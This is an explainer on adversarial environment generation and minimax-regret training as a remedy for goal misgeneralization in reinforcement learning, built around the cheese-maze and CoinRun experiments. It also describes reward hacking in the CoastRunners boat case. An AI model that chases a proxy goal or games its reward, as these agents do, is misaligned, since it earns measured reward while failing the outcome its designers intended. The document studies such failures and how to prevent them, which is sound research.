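# Adversarial environment generation for separating proxy goals from intended outcomes

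## Proxy goals, intended outcomes and adversarially chosen training environments

Adversarial environment generation is a training method in which a search process looks for situations where a learning program does badly, and the program then trains on them. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers developed the method mainly to make such programs more skilled and more robust. More recently, some have used it to address a different problem, in which programs become good at the wrong task because something other than the intended outcome coincided with the reward throughout training.

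### The cheese in the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the problem, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The maze is a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, one starting square for the mouse and one square with the cheese. On each move, the mouse can try to go up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 moves.

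A *level* is one maze, with the walls, mouse and cheese in particular squares. The *level space* is the set of all mazes the designer's software can build by changing those positions. The mouse's *policy* is its rule for choosing a move given what it observes. Its *return* is the reward it collects over an episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every move of delay, so a shorter route to the same reward gives a higher return.

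Now suppose the cheese lies in the top-left corner in nearly every training level. In those levels, a mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner take the same paths and earn the same return. "Go to the cheese" is the *intended goal*, the one the designer wants. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same behaviour in most training levels but not in all levels. Training rewards the two goals almost equally. They lead to different behaviour only in a level where the cheese is somewhere else, called a *distinguishing level*.

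*Regret* measures the difference as the best return achievable in a level minus the return that the current policy gets there. In this maze the best return is γ^(d−1), where γ is the discount factor and d is the number of moves on the shortest path to the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the cheese 11 moves away, the best return is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. A mouse that walks to the empty corner and stays there until time runs out gets 0, so its regret is about 0.90. If the cheese is back in the corner and the same mouse takes the shortest path to it, its regret is 0.

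### The CoinRun experiment

The mouse is a toy example, but the same failure occurs in more complex games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) presented the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses the video game CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the unmodified training set, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably.

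Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This happened even though CoinRun had plenty of training levels. According to *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to the field by the university group Agents Lab, even simple games need upwards of 10,000 training levels before an agent does as well on unseen levels of the same sort as on familiar ones. CoinRun had ten times that many. They all varied the terrain, but never where the coin stood relative to the end of the level, which was what mattered.

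When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the failure largely went away, and more randomization helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2 percent as enough to prevent the failure, but note that nobody had tried smaller shares in that game. The share needed varies by task. In their own corner maze, ordinary training failed until about 10 percent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 percent was enough.

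The CoinRun agent's behaviour fit "go to the end" and "go to the wall" equally well, so the researchers made the end wall permeable to distinguish them. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. Yet its critic, which estimates how good a situation is, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. One training run had thus produced two different proxies for the coin in two components of the same agent.

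This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from a failure of capability, using an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. With its view turned upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability. But when a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated penalties, although it could observe its own negative rewards. It did worse than an agent moving at random, which would have ended up near zero.

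Goal misgeneralization is hard to define formally. Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent's path is better explained by a policy optimizing some reward or by an arbitrary rule with no objective. If the first explanation fits better and the reward is low, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low". Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Without this condition, an agent that couldn't reach the coin might be mistaken for one with the wrong goal.

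Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to adopt a proxy over the intended goal when the proxy rests on simpler features or leads to reward more often. Their game of keys and chests illustrates the second case. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always useful. When the proportions were reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless to it.

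### A wrong goal and a wrong reward

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with a fault in the reward. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin, wherever the coin was.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising machine behaviour, retells the case of an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the boat to win the race, but they rewarded the agent with the in-game score, which also counts targets hit along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, yet its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning high measured reward without achieving the outcome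 the reward was meant to track.

In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues give a practical test for telling a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal. If the reward is wrong, the misbehaving agent scores well on it, as the circling boat did. If the reward is correct but the agent has learned the wrong goal, it scores badly as soon as the two goals require different behavior, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin and got no reward.

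The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the same two faults as goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, and uses the coin experiment as an example of the latter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can occur together, when a designer specifies an imperfect goal and the system then generalises badly from it. The effect of a faulty reward also depends partly on the environment. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle on a track without a lagoon.

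The distinction determines which failures an automated search for bad environments can find, because regret depends on the reward. If an adversary computed regret from the CoastRunners score, the lagoon would look like a success, since the boat already earns more there than it could by completing the course. With the CoinRun reward, the same adversary would measure high regret whenever the agent ran past a coin it could have taken. The method therefore needs a reward that stays correct in the unusual levels the search finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume such a reward, but concede that in practice it may be wrong in corner cases.

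### From random levels to chosen ones

The usual way to train on many levels is *domain randomization*, which draws each level from a fixed distribution and trains the policy to do well on average. No adversary chooses the levels, and the distribution doesn't change with the learner's performance.

The corner-seeking mouse can persist through training because its failures are averaged over all the levels. Suppose one level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse's regret in each of those levels is 0.90. Its average shortfall over the whole training set is then 0.0009. No real training run recovers the last thousandth of the return, so a policy with the wrong goal can count as fully trained. Drawing more levels from the same distribution doesn't change the proportion that have the cheese away from the corner.

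*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) proposed making the distribution of training environments depend on the learner. In *unsupervised environment design* (UED), the developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles in a maze, but doesn't have to decide how often each setting appears. A teacher process picks settings to suit the current policy, the policy trains on the resulting levels, and the teacher picks again for the updated policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the teacher as assigning every level a score and seeking out high-scoring levels. If all levels have the same score, UED reduces to the older method, domain randomization.

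The levels a teacher generates depend heavily on how it scores them. A teacher that only looks for levels where the learner gets little reward will wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues instead used regret, which is zero in an impossible level because no agent could have done better. Their algorithm, PAIRED, estimates regret by comparing the learner's reward with a second agent's.

Dennis and colleagues wanted to produce a curriculum, a sequence of levels that grows harder as the learner improves, and zero-shot transfer, meaning good performance in unfamiliar environments without further training. They were not studying proxy goals. The closest they came was a remark in their broader impact statement that generated environments might expose troublesome cases before deployment.

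Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the connection five years later. A mouse that heads for the corner has high regret in distinguishing levels where it could have reached the cheese. If it is otherwise competent, it has little or no regret in other levels. A teacher that maximizes regret will therefore come to favour distinguishing levels, even if nobody has guessed that the proxy is "go to the corner". This is the main attraction of the approach, since a designer who knew the proxy could move the cheese by hand. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods the team tested led to the intended behaviour when 1 percent of the underlying levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10 percent.

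A teacher can choose only from the levels the software can build. If every maze it can build has the cheese in the corner, no teacher can find one where going to the cheese differs from going to the corner.

### Adversary against learner

Moving the cheese removes one proxy, but the agent may not learn the intended goal instead. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it couldn't rely on position. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned colour as a proxy in place of location.

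Predicting the next proxy is difficult. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. In about 90 percent of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. But shape generally outweighed colour in these mazes, the reverse of the yellow gem result. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted after a later stage with a different target, and could hinder learning new ones, so a proxy may be harder to remove if the adversary catches it late.

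Proxies can also appear because the learner has improved. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly the fewer are left. While the agent was bad at chopping, "chop faster" and "chop sustainably" led to the same behavior. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to chop sustainably. A search early in that run for situations that separate the two goals would have come too soon.

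The adversary may even introduce a proxy of its own. Agents Lab gives the example of a cave where plants tend to grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside. If levels with lava by the exit are harder, the adversary could build them systematically, and the agent would learn to associate lava with the exit, which is the opposite of the pattern in real caves.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about the longer run because they expect more capable learning systems to make more capable adversaries, which should be better at finding or constructing the rare levels where regret is high. This argument is theoretical, and their experiments use small grid worlds. Their guarantee covers a policy that has come close to minimizing its worst-case regret, but training may not produce one. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that several agents learning against one another may never converge. Progress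 in AI also speeds up both the adversary and the learner, so success depends on whether the adversary can find levels that separate the current proxy from the intended goal faster than the learner forms new proxies.

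## Defining the environments that tell a proxy from the intended goal

Moving the cheese out of the corner doesn't always separate the two goals. If walls completely enclose the cheese, every mouse earns nothing, whether it heads for the corner or the cheese, so training on that maze can't favour one goal over the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues handle such cases with a definition based on how badly a policy can do on the intended goal while pursuing the proxy perfectly.

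### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

Their framework starts with an environment that has no reward and a space of levels, Θ. Each level θ fixes how an episode starts and what each action does. A goal is a separate reward function, so one can score the same behaviour in the same maze under the intended goal R ("reach the cheese") and the proxy goal R̃ ("reach the corner"). The expected return of a policy π in level θ is V^R(π; θ) under the intended goal and V^R̃(π; θ) under the proxy. A policy is optimal for a goal in a level if no other policy has a higher expected return there.

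A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ)

Training in such a level never penalizes a learner for pursuing the proxy well.

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable return on the intended goal. The threshold C is zero or larger.

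If C is 0, every level belongs to one class or the other, but with a larger C, some levels belong to neither. For example, in a maze where the cheese is 70 moves from the mouse and the discount factor is 0.99, the best return is 0.99^69, or just under 0.5, so no policy can lose more than that. The maze is 0-distinguishing if the mouse can reach the corner and ignore the cheese, but it isn't 0.5-distinguishing.

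C measures distance from the best outcome rather than harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* criticizes such measures because they don't separate beneficial results from damaging ones, and proposes comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. By that standard, the corner-seeking mouse is useless but harmless, since it earns 0, as an empty maze would. The agent that followed the wrong partner through the coloured spheres did worse than if it hadn't been deployed.

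### Five mazes

The table applies the definitions to five mazes. In mazes with a path to the cheese, the best return is about 0.90, as in the earlier example. The proxy reward is 1 the first time the mouse steps into the corner. The fourth column gives the lowest return on the intended goal among policies that are optimal for the proxy.

| Cheese | Corner | Best return | Lowest return of a proxy-optimal policy | Class |
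|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | Reachable | 0.90 | 0.90 | Non-distinguishing |
| In the corner | Enclosed by walls | 0 | 0 | Non-distinguishing |
| Elsewhere, reachable | Reachable without touching the cheese | 0.90 | 0 | Distinguishing |
| Elsewhere, reachable | Enclosed by walls | 0.90 | 0 | Distinguishing |
| Elsewhere, enclosed by walls | Reachable | 0 | 0 | Non-distinguishing |

When the cheese is in a reachable corner, a shortest path to the cheese is also a shortest path to the corner. When walls enclose that corner, the maze is unsolvable and every policy earns 0 under both goals, so all policies are optimal for both.

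When the cheese is not in the corner and the agent can reach both squares, taking the shortest path to the corner and staying there is optimal for the proxy but earns no reward under the intended goal. The maze is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.90.

In the maze with an enclosed corner, no mouse can reach the corner, so every policy earns 0 on the proxy and is therefore proxy-optimal. That includes a policy that avoids the cheese, which makes the level distinguishing, but also one that takes the shortest path to the cheese. For this reason, the full name of the class in the paper is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". The definition requires only that some proxy-optimal policy does badly, and the policy in training may be a different one. For example, suppose the cheese sits in the only passage to the corner. The episode ends when the mouse touches the cheese, so the corner is unreachable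 and the level counts as distinguishing. Yet a mouse that walks towards the corner will run into the cheese and incur no regret.

In the last maze, a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse may behave differently, but neither can reach the cheese, so both earn the same reward. If the designer instead wanted the mouse to reach the corner and the cheese were the proxy, the same maze would be distinguishing. The definitions are deliberately asymmetric because they concern only whether training discourages the proxy.

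In their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a rougher rule that counts any maze with the cheese outside the corner as distinguishing. About 7 percent of the mazes with randomly placed cheese are unsolvable, so the true share of distinguishing mazes is a little lower than the stated one. About 18 percent are unsolvable when the cheese is in the corner, where two walls are enough to seal it off.

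The definitions fit some tasks less well. In the team's version of the keys-and-chests game, a mouse that collects too many keys still opens chests, but later than it should. The loss depends on the layout, and is zero if all the keys lie on the shortest route through the chests. The team therefore classifies these levels by the number of keys and chests, treating levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as non-distinguishing and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as distinguishing.

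### How a policy with the wrong goal passes training

Goal misgeneralization becomes a danger when distinguishing levels are rare in training and common in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was 0.

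Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the paper assumes that training may end with any policy whose average return over the training levels is within a tolerance ε of the highest possible average. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as they already do in the cheese maze.

Theorem 1 is that if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy at deployment but has an average return on the intended goal there that is more than β × C below the best possible.

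The proof constructs this policy by specifying its behaviour separately for each level, which is possible because policies in this framework observe the whole level. In every C-distinguishing level, the policy does something that is optimal for the proxy but falls more than C short on the intended goal. Such behaviour exists by definition. In every other level, the policy does anything that is optimal for the proxy. The policy is therefore optimal for the proxy in every level, and the last step is to add up its losses on the intended goal.

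In training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, because there whatever is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, the whole range of the return. Therefore:

average loss in training ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α ≤ ε

This puts the policy within the tolerance. At deployment it again loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, but it loses more than C in each of the others:

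average loss at deployment > β × C + (1 − β) × 0 = βC

Suppose 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01), training comes within 0.02 of the best average return (ε = 0.02), 90 percent of deployment levels are distinguishing (β = 0.9), and C is 0.5. The policy loses at most 0.01 of average return in training, which is half the tolerance, but more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at deployment.

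The actual losses can be well above that minimum. If every distinguishing maze had the cheese 11 moves away, a mouse that stayed in the corner would lose about 0.009 in training and 0.81 at deployment.

Adding distinguishing levels eventually rules this policy out. It loses more than αC in training, so with C at 0.5 and ε at 0.02 it can't pass once α reaches 0.04. But a policy that makes the same mistake in only half of the distinguishing levels would still pass at α = 0.04, since it loses at most 0.02. Training for longer should also help by reducing ε. In the variant with the dish, domain randomization at α = 0.001 gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps, though extra training helped much less at smaller values of α.

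### Possible, but not necessarily likely

Theorem 1 proves that a policy with the wrong goal can pass training, but not how likely training is to produce one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they don't model what networks tend to learn. With the numbers above, a mouse that finds the cheese in every maze is also within the tolerance, and so is one that finds it in the corner but stands still when the cheese is anywhere else.

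Their dish experiments show how much the theorem leaves open. The network receives each maze as a stack of grids, with a separate grid for the cheese's position. When the dish also had a single grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small values of α. When the researchers repeated the dish's position on several grids, keeping the two goals and the range of α the same, domain randomization became much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish.

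*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, and found that changing only the random seed used in training could switch the agent's preference from colour to shape. Brown and Young found that when an agent trained on two targets that shared a colour or a shape, reversing the training order could significantly change which objects it ended up pursuing.

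A more general explanation is that training favours simple policies. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the corner maze without its inner walls. They placed the cheese at random in 60 percent of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. In a representative run, the mouse at first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then took a shortest path to the corner, choosing one that passed through the cheese if there was one. It learned to go straight to the cheese only after that. If training had stopped earlier, the mouse would have sought the corner, even though the cheese was placed at random in most episodes.

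The team estimated each policy's complexity from how little the network's weights could vary without making the policy worse. Over 25 runs, the average estimate rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. But when the team raised the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99, the second stage never appeared at this share of random placements.

Their theory predicts when a learner should give up a simple policy for a better but more complex one. The switch should come when n / log n reaches Δλ / ΔG, where n is the number of episodes the learner has seen, Δλ is the difference in complexity and ΔG is the difference in average regret. Rare distinguishing levels make ΔG small, so if the complexities stay the same, corner-seeking should last far longer than it would if half the mazes were distinguishing. This makes the policy in Theorem 1 a realistic worry when the proxy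 is simpler than the intended goal. But the theory describes an idealized learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that exactly how it relates to training networks in practice is still an open question.

### What the designer must be able to build

A designer doesn't need to know the proxy or which levels are distinguishing. The definitions and the proof use the proxy, but an adversary can compute regret from the intended reward alone.

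However, training must be able to use distinguishing levels once the search finds them, and the reward must still be correct on those levels. The level space must therefore contain them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this is often feasible because simulators and learned environment models can produce a very wide range of situations.

Suppose the level space has no distinguishing levels because the software always puts the cheese in the corner. By definition, a mouse that is optimal for the corner then has zero regret in every level, and so in every mixture of levels. It ties with a mouse that seeks the cheese, both in ordinary training and in training against a perfect regret-maximizing adversary. Neither longer training nor a better search can break the tie. The paper's second theorem still guarantees that a policy with nearly the smallest possible worst-case regret will not misgeneralize,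 but only on deployment levels from the same level space, which excludes mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

The designer therefore has to make the cheese's position a parameter that the search can change. In experiments where every supplied maze had the cheese in its usual place, an adversary that could edit only the walls and the mouse's starting square could not create a level that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. When the researchers also let the adversary move the cheese, it prevented the failure.

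The range of variation may not have to match deployment. In another test, the distinguishing mazes had the cheese only within a small square around the corner. In some cases, regret-based training still produced mice that could find cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did poorly for every size of square.

The learner must also be able to observe what distinguishes one level from another. In the cheese maze, it sees every wall, its own position and the cheese. A straight corridor 13 squares long, with the mouse in the middle and the cheese hidden at one end or the other, would not meet this requirement. If the mouse picks the right end, it gets 0.99^5, or about 0.95. If it picks the wrong end and turns back, it gets 0.99^17, or about 0.84. No policy can bring its average regret over the two levels below about 0.05, even if it has the right goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call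 this *irreducible regret*, and their guarantee weakens when the adversary can find more irreducible regret than deployment contains.

If the designer cannot build a distinguishing level before deployment, the paper suggests relying on different assumptions. For example, the agent could recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do, though asking has some downside.

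## Choosing what the adversary maximises

Even when the level space includes mazes with the cheese away from the corner, they may be a tiny fraction of it, so the adversary needs a score that ranks them above other levels. Researchers have mainly considered three: the lowest return, the highest regret, and *learnability*, which is the learner's success rate in a level multiplied by its failure rate.

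The table applies all three, with invented numbers, to a mouse that has learned to head for the corner. It leaves out discounting, so the mouse's return in a maze is the share of attempts in which it reaches the cheese.

| Maze | Best return | Mouse's return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, short path | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in the corner, winding path | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
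| Cheese elsewhere, reachable | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheese enclosed by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes return picks the maze with the enclosed cheese. One that maximizes learnability picks the maze with the winding path, which the mouse completes half the time. Only the adversary that maximizes regret picks the distinguishing maze, where the mouse reaches the cheese in a few attempts, by chance.

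Dennis and colleagues match training methods to decision rules that predate machine learning and apply when nobody knows how likely each situation is. Domain randomization follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all situations as equally likely. Training on environments chosen to minimise the agent's return follows Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and training on environments chosen to maximise its regret follows Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule.

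### Lowest return

The lowest-return score leaves out what was achievable. It can't separate a maze where this mouse fails from a maze where any mouse would.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective can fail to remove the wrong goal. It ranks each policy by its return in its worst level. If the level space contains a single unsolvable maze, every policy's worst return is 0, so all policies tie, including the one that heads for the corner. More generally, a policy can be optimal by this standard even if its return in every level is no higher than the best achievable in the adversary's hardest level.

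That floor is useful if it is high enough. If a designer could guarantee that every maze had a path to the cheese of 70 moves or fewer, then with a discount factor of 0.99, an optimal policy would need a return of at least about 0.5 in every maze. A mouse that ignored the cheese would fall short, but one that took 70 moves to reach cheese 11 moves away could still be optimal under this objective.

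To test the lowest-return adversary, the team took three regret-based training methods and replaced the regret score with the negative of the mouse's latest average return. Each method keeps a *level buffer*, a stored set of high-scoring levels used for training. The buffers quickly filled with mazes where the mouse earned nothing. In most settings, about 80 percent of the mazes in the buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of the underlying mazes with the cheese in the corner. Even when the cheese was placed randomly in all the underlying mazes, which made only about 7 percent of them unsolvable, around half of those in the buffer were unsolvable. The trained mice failed in both the distinguishing mazes and the ordinary ones with the cheese in the corner, which domain randomization easily teaches a mouse to solve.

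The team suspects the method failed mainly because the mouse had no reward to learn from. A solvable maze that is far too hard for the mouse also gives it no reward, so filtering out the unsolvable mazes might not have fixed the problem.

### Learnability

If a learner solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). It is 0 when the learner always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when the learner succeeds half the time. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from earlier work on curricula and explains it as expected improvement, where p is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from and 1 − p is how much the learner could still improve. Unlike regret, learnability can be calculated without knowing the best achievable return.

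The Sampling For Learnability algorithm runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels by default and stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the policy on an equal mix of stored and random levels, and rebuilds the store after 50 rounds. It beat existing regret-based methods in simulated robot navigation and in two grid worlds, including on the levels where each method did worst.

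This result is stronger evidence against the regret estimates those methods used than against regret itself. In the single-robot task, the researchers could check which levels were solvable. A score of 1 − p, restricted to solvable levels, comes close to true regret, and it did as well as learnability. Without that restriction, the score was in effect the lowest-return objective, and it did badly because it gave unsolvable levels the maximum score of 1.

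Judging from its formula, learnability should have a drawback for finding proxy goals, though these experiments didn't test it. A mouse that pursued the corner perfectly would never reach the cheese in the table's third maze, so that maze would score 0, the same as an unsolvable one. The adversary would keep supplying winding paths to the corner, which make the mouse better at pursuing the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization, and think it might help to the extent that it leads to training on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

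There is still a good reason to avoid levels that the learner never solves. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) uses the score to choose questions for training language models. RLOO and GRPO, two algorithms for such training, compare each attempt's reward with the average over several attempts at the same question. If all the attempts fail, every difference is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Actor-Curator* (2026) calculates that under GRPO the average size of the training signal is 2√(p(1 − p)), which also peaks when the success rate p is 50 percent.

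The same problem could affect a regret-maximizing adversary. If the mouse reaches the cheese in 5 percent of attempts and the algorithm compares eight attempts at a time, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time. The adversary would have found the right maze, but the mouse would usually learn nothing from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their mice with a critic, which makes this less of a problem. If the critic predicts a reward for walking to the corner, finding nothing there discourages the walk, even if the mouse has never found the cheese.

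The original learnability score is also defined only for tasks with a clear success or failure. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) extends it to other deterministic tasks. It scores each level by the spread of returns within that level and reduces the score if the level's average return is far from the overall mean.

### Minimax expected regret

The third objective, *minimax expected regret*, comes with a guarantee against goal misgeneralization. Let G(π; Λ) be the average regret of policy π when levels come from the distribution Λ, measured with the intended reward. The adversary may choose any Λ over the level space. Since an average can't exceed its largest term, the adversary does the most damage by putting all the weight on a level with the highest regret. The objective is therefore to find a policy whose highest regret on any level is as small as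 possible.

As before, training may stop slightly short of the ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept any policy within a tolerance ε:

max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ≤ (min over π′ of max over Λ of G(π′; Λ)) + ε

Theorem 2 states that every such policy has an average return at deployment within ε of the best possible, for any deployment distribution over the same level space.

In the proof, the deployment distribution is one of the distributions the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret at deployment can't exceed its worst-case regret. By assumption, that worst-case regret is at most ε above the smallest that any policy can achieve.

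The next step is to show that this smallest value is 0. Policies in this framework observe the level, so one policy can copy the best behaviour for each level separately. It has no regret in any level, and so none under any distribution. Putting the steps together:

regret at deployment ≤ worst-case regret ≤ 0 + ε

A single policy can be optimal in every level, so average regret at deployment equals how far average return falls below its maximum. This completes the proof.

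In the earlier example, a policy within 0.02 of the best average return in training could lose more than 0.45 at deployment, whereas a policy within 0.02 of the smallest worst-case regret can lose at most 0.02. The mouse that heads for the corner fails this regret criterion because it has a regret of 0.90 in some maze, and the adversary can choose that maze every time, even if it is one in a billion.

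The same tolerance is much stricter when applied to worst-case regret than to the average. A mouse that finds the cheese in every maze but one can have a nearly perfect average and still be far from minimizing its worst-case regret. In the team's experiments, some policies trained by regret-based methods did not meet this stricter standard.

The converse also holds. If a policy is within ε of the best average return under every possible distribution of levels, its regret is at most ε under every distribution, including the worst one. Regret is never negative, so no other policy can have a worst-case regret more than ε lower, and the policy meets the minimax standard. A designer who wants robustness to every shift within the level space therefore needs a minimax regret policy, whatever method produces it.

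This doesn't make an adversary necessary in practice, because other training methods may happen to find such a policy, and a designer who worries about only one shift doesn't need a policy that handles others.

### How much the guarantee establishes

The statement of Theorem 2 includes the proxy goal, but the proof uses only the intended reward. The theorem therefore covers all proxies, including ones nobody has thought of, as well as failures caused by a lack of skill. But it only establishes that the policy gets good returns in every level the adversary could have chosen, not what the policy is pursuing.

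The difference matters when the deployed maze is outside the level space. Suppose the cheese is the only yellow object in every maze the software can build. A mouse that seeks yellow objects can then have zero regret in all of those mazes and satisfy the theorem with ε = 0. If the deployed maze also contains a yellow brick, the theorem has no bearing on whether the mouse goes to the brick or the cheese.

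With minimax regret, the hard part is finding the distinguishing levels within the level space. They can be arbitrarily rare as long as the adversary finds them, whereas domain randomization needs them to be common enough to affect the average. A 13-by-13 grid allows more than 10^50 mazes, so no adversary can check them all.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the loss at deployment when the adversary is imperfect. If the policy is within ε of the best response to the adversary's levels, and the adversary chooses levels whose regret is within δ of the highest it could cause that policy, the loss is at most ε + δ. In a second version, the adversary responds to each policy with levels whose regret is within η of the highest, and the bound is ε + η. Both bounds increase linearly with the adversary's error.

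A bound that grows linearly with the adversary's error is reassuring only if the error is small. If a mouse heads for the corner and the adversary overlooks every maze with the cheese elsewhere, the adversary finds no regret even though one of those mazes would give a regret of 0.90, so δ is 0.90. With ε at 0.02, the bound allows a loss of 0.92, which is more than the 0.90 the mouse could have earned in that maze. The designer also can't determine δ from the training run, because low measured regret could mean either that the mouse has learned to find cheese or that the adversary hasn't found the mazes where the mouse fails.

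The experiments show signs of such oversights. The team tested trained mice on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Mice trained with more advanced methods, or with more distinguishing levels, found the cheese in more positions, but some still failed to collect it from particular squares.

### When the learner can't see which level it is in

The proof also relied on a single policy being optimal in every level. That isn't always possible when two levels look the same to the learner, as in the corridor with the hidden cheese.

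*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with a pair of T-shaped mazes. The agent comes to a fork with the goal hidden at the end of one arm, which is the left arm in one maze and the right arm in the other. The agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one.

Suppose the agent goes left with probability q. When the goal is on the left, its expected return is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The best possible return is 1, so its regret is 2 − 2q. When the goal is on the right, its regret is 2q. Reducing one regret raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at q = 0.5, where both are 1. Training cannot bring the worst-case regret below this value, so it is the irreducible regret here.

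If the level space also includes ordinary mazes that are fully visible to the agent and give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal, regret in those mazes can't exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret will settle on the two T-mazes, choosing each half of the time, because their regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains. It will stop choosing ordinary mazes, even though the agent could still improve on them. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

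If the ordinary mazes contain cheese, usually in the corner, stagnation can preserve the proxy. A mouse that guesses at the fork in the T-mazes has a worst-case regret of 1, whether it finds the cheese in all the other mazes or just walks to the corner. Both are minimax regret policies, so the objective does not favour the one that finds the cheese.

Switching to learnability might not help. As long as the mouse guesses at random, it succeeds in half its attempts at each T-maze, so both mazes have the highest possible learnability even though there is nothing left to learn.

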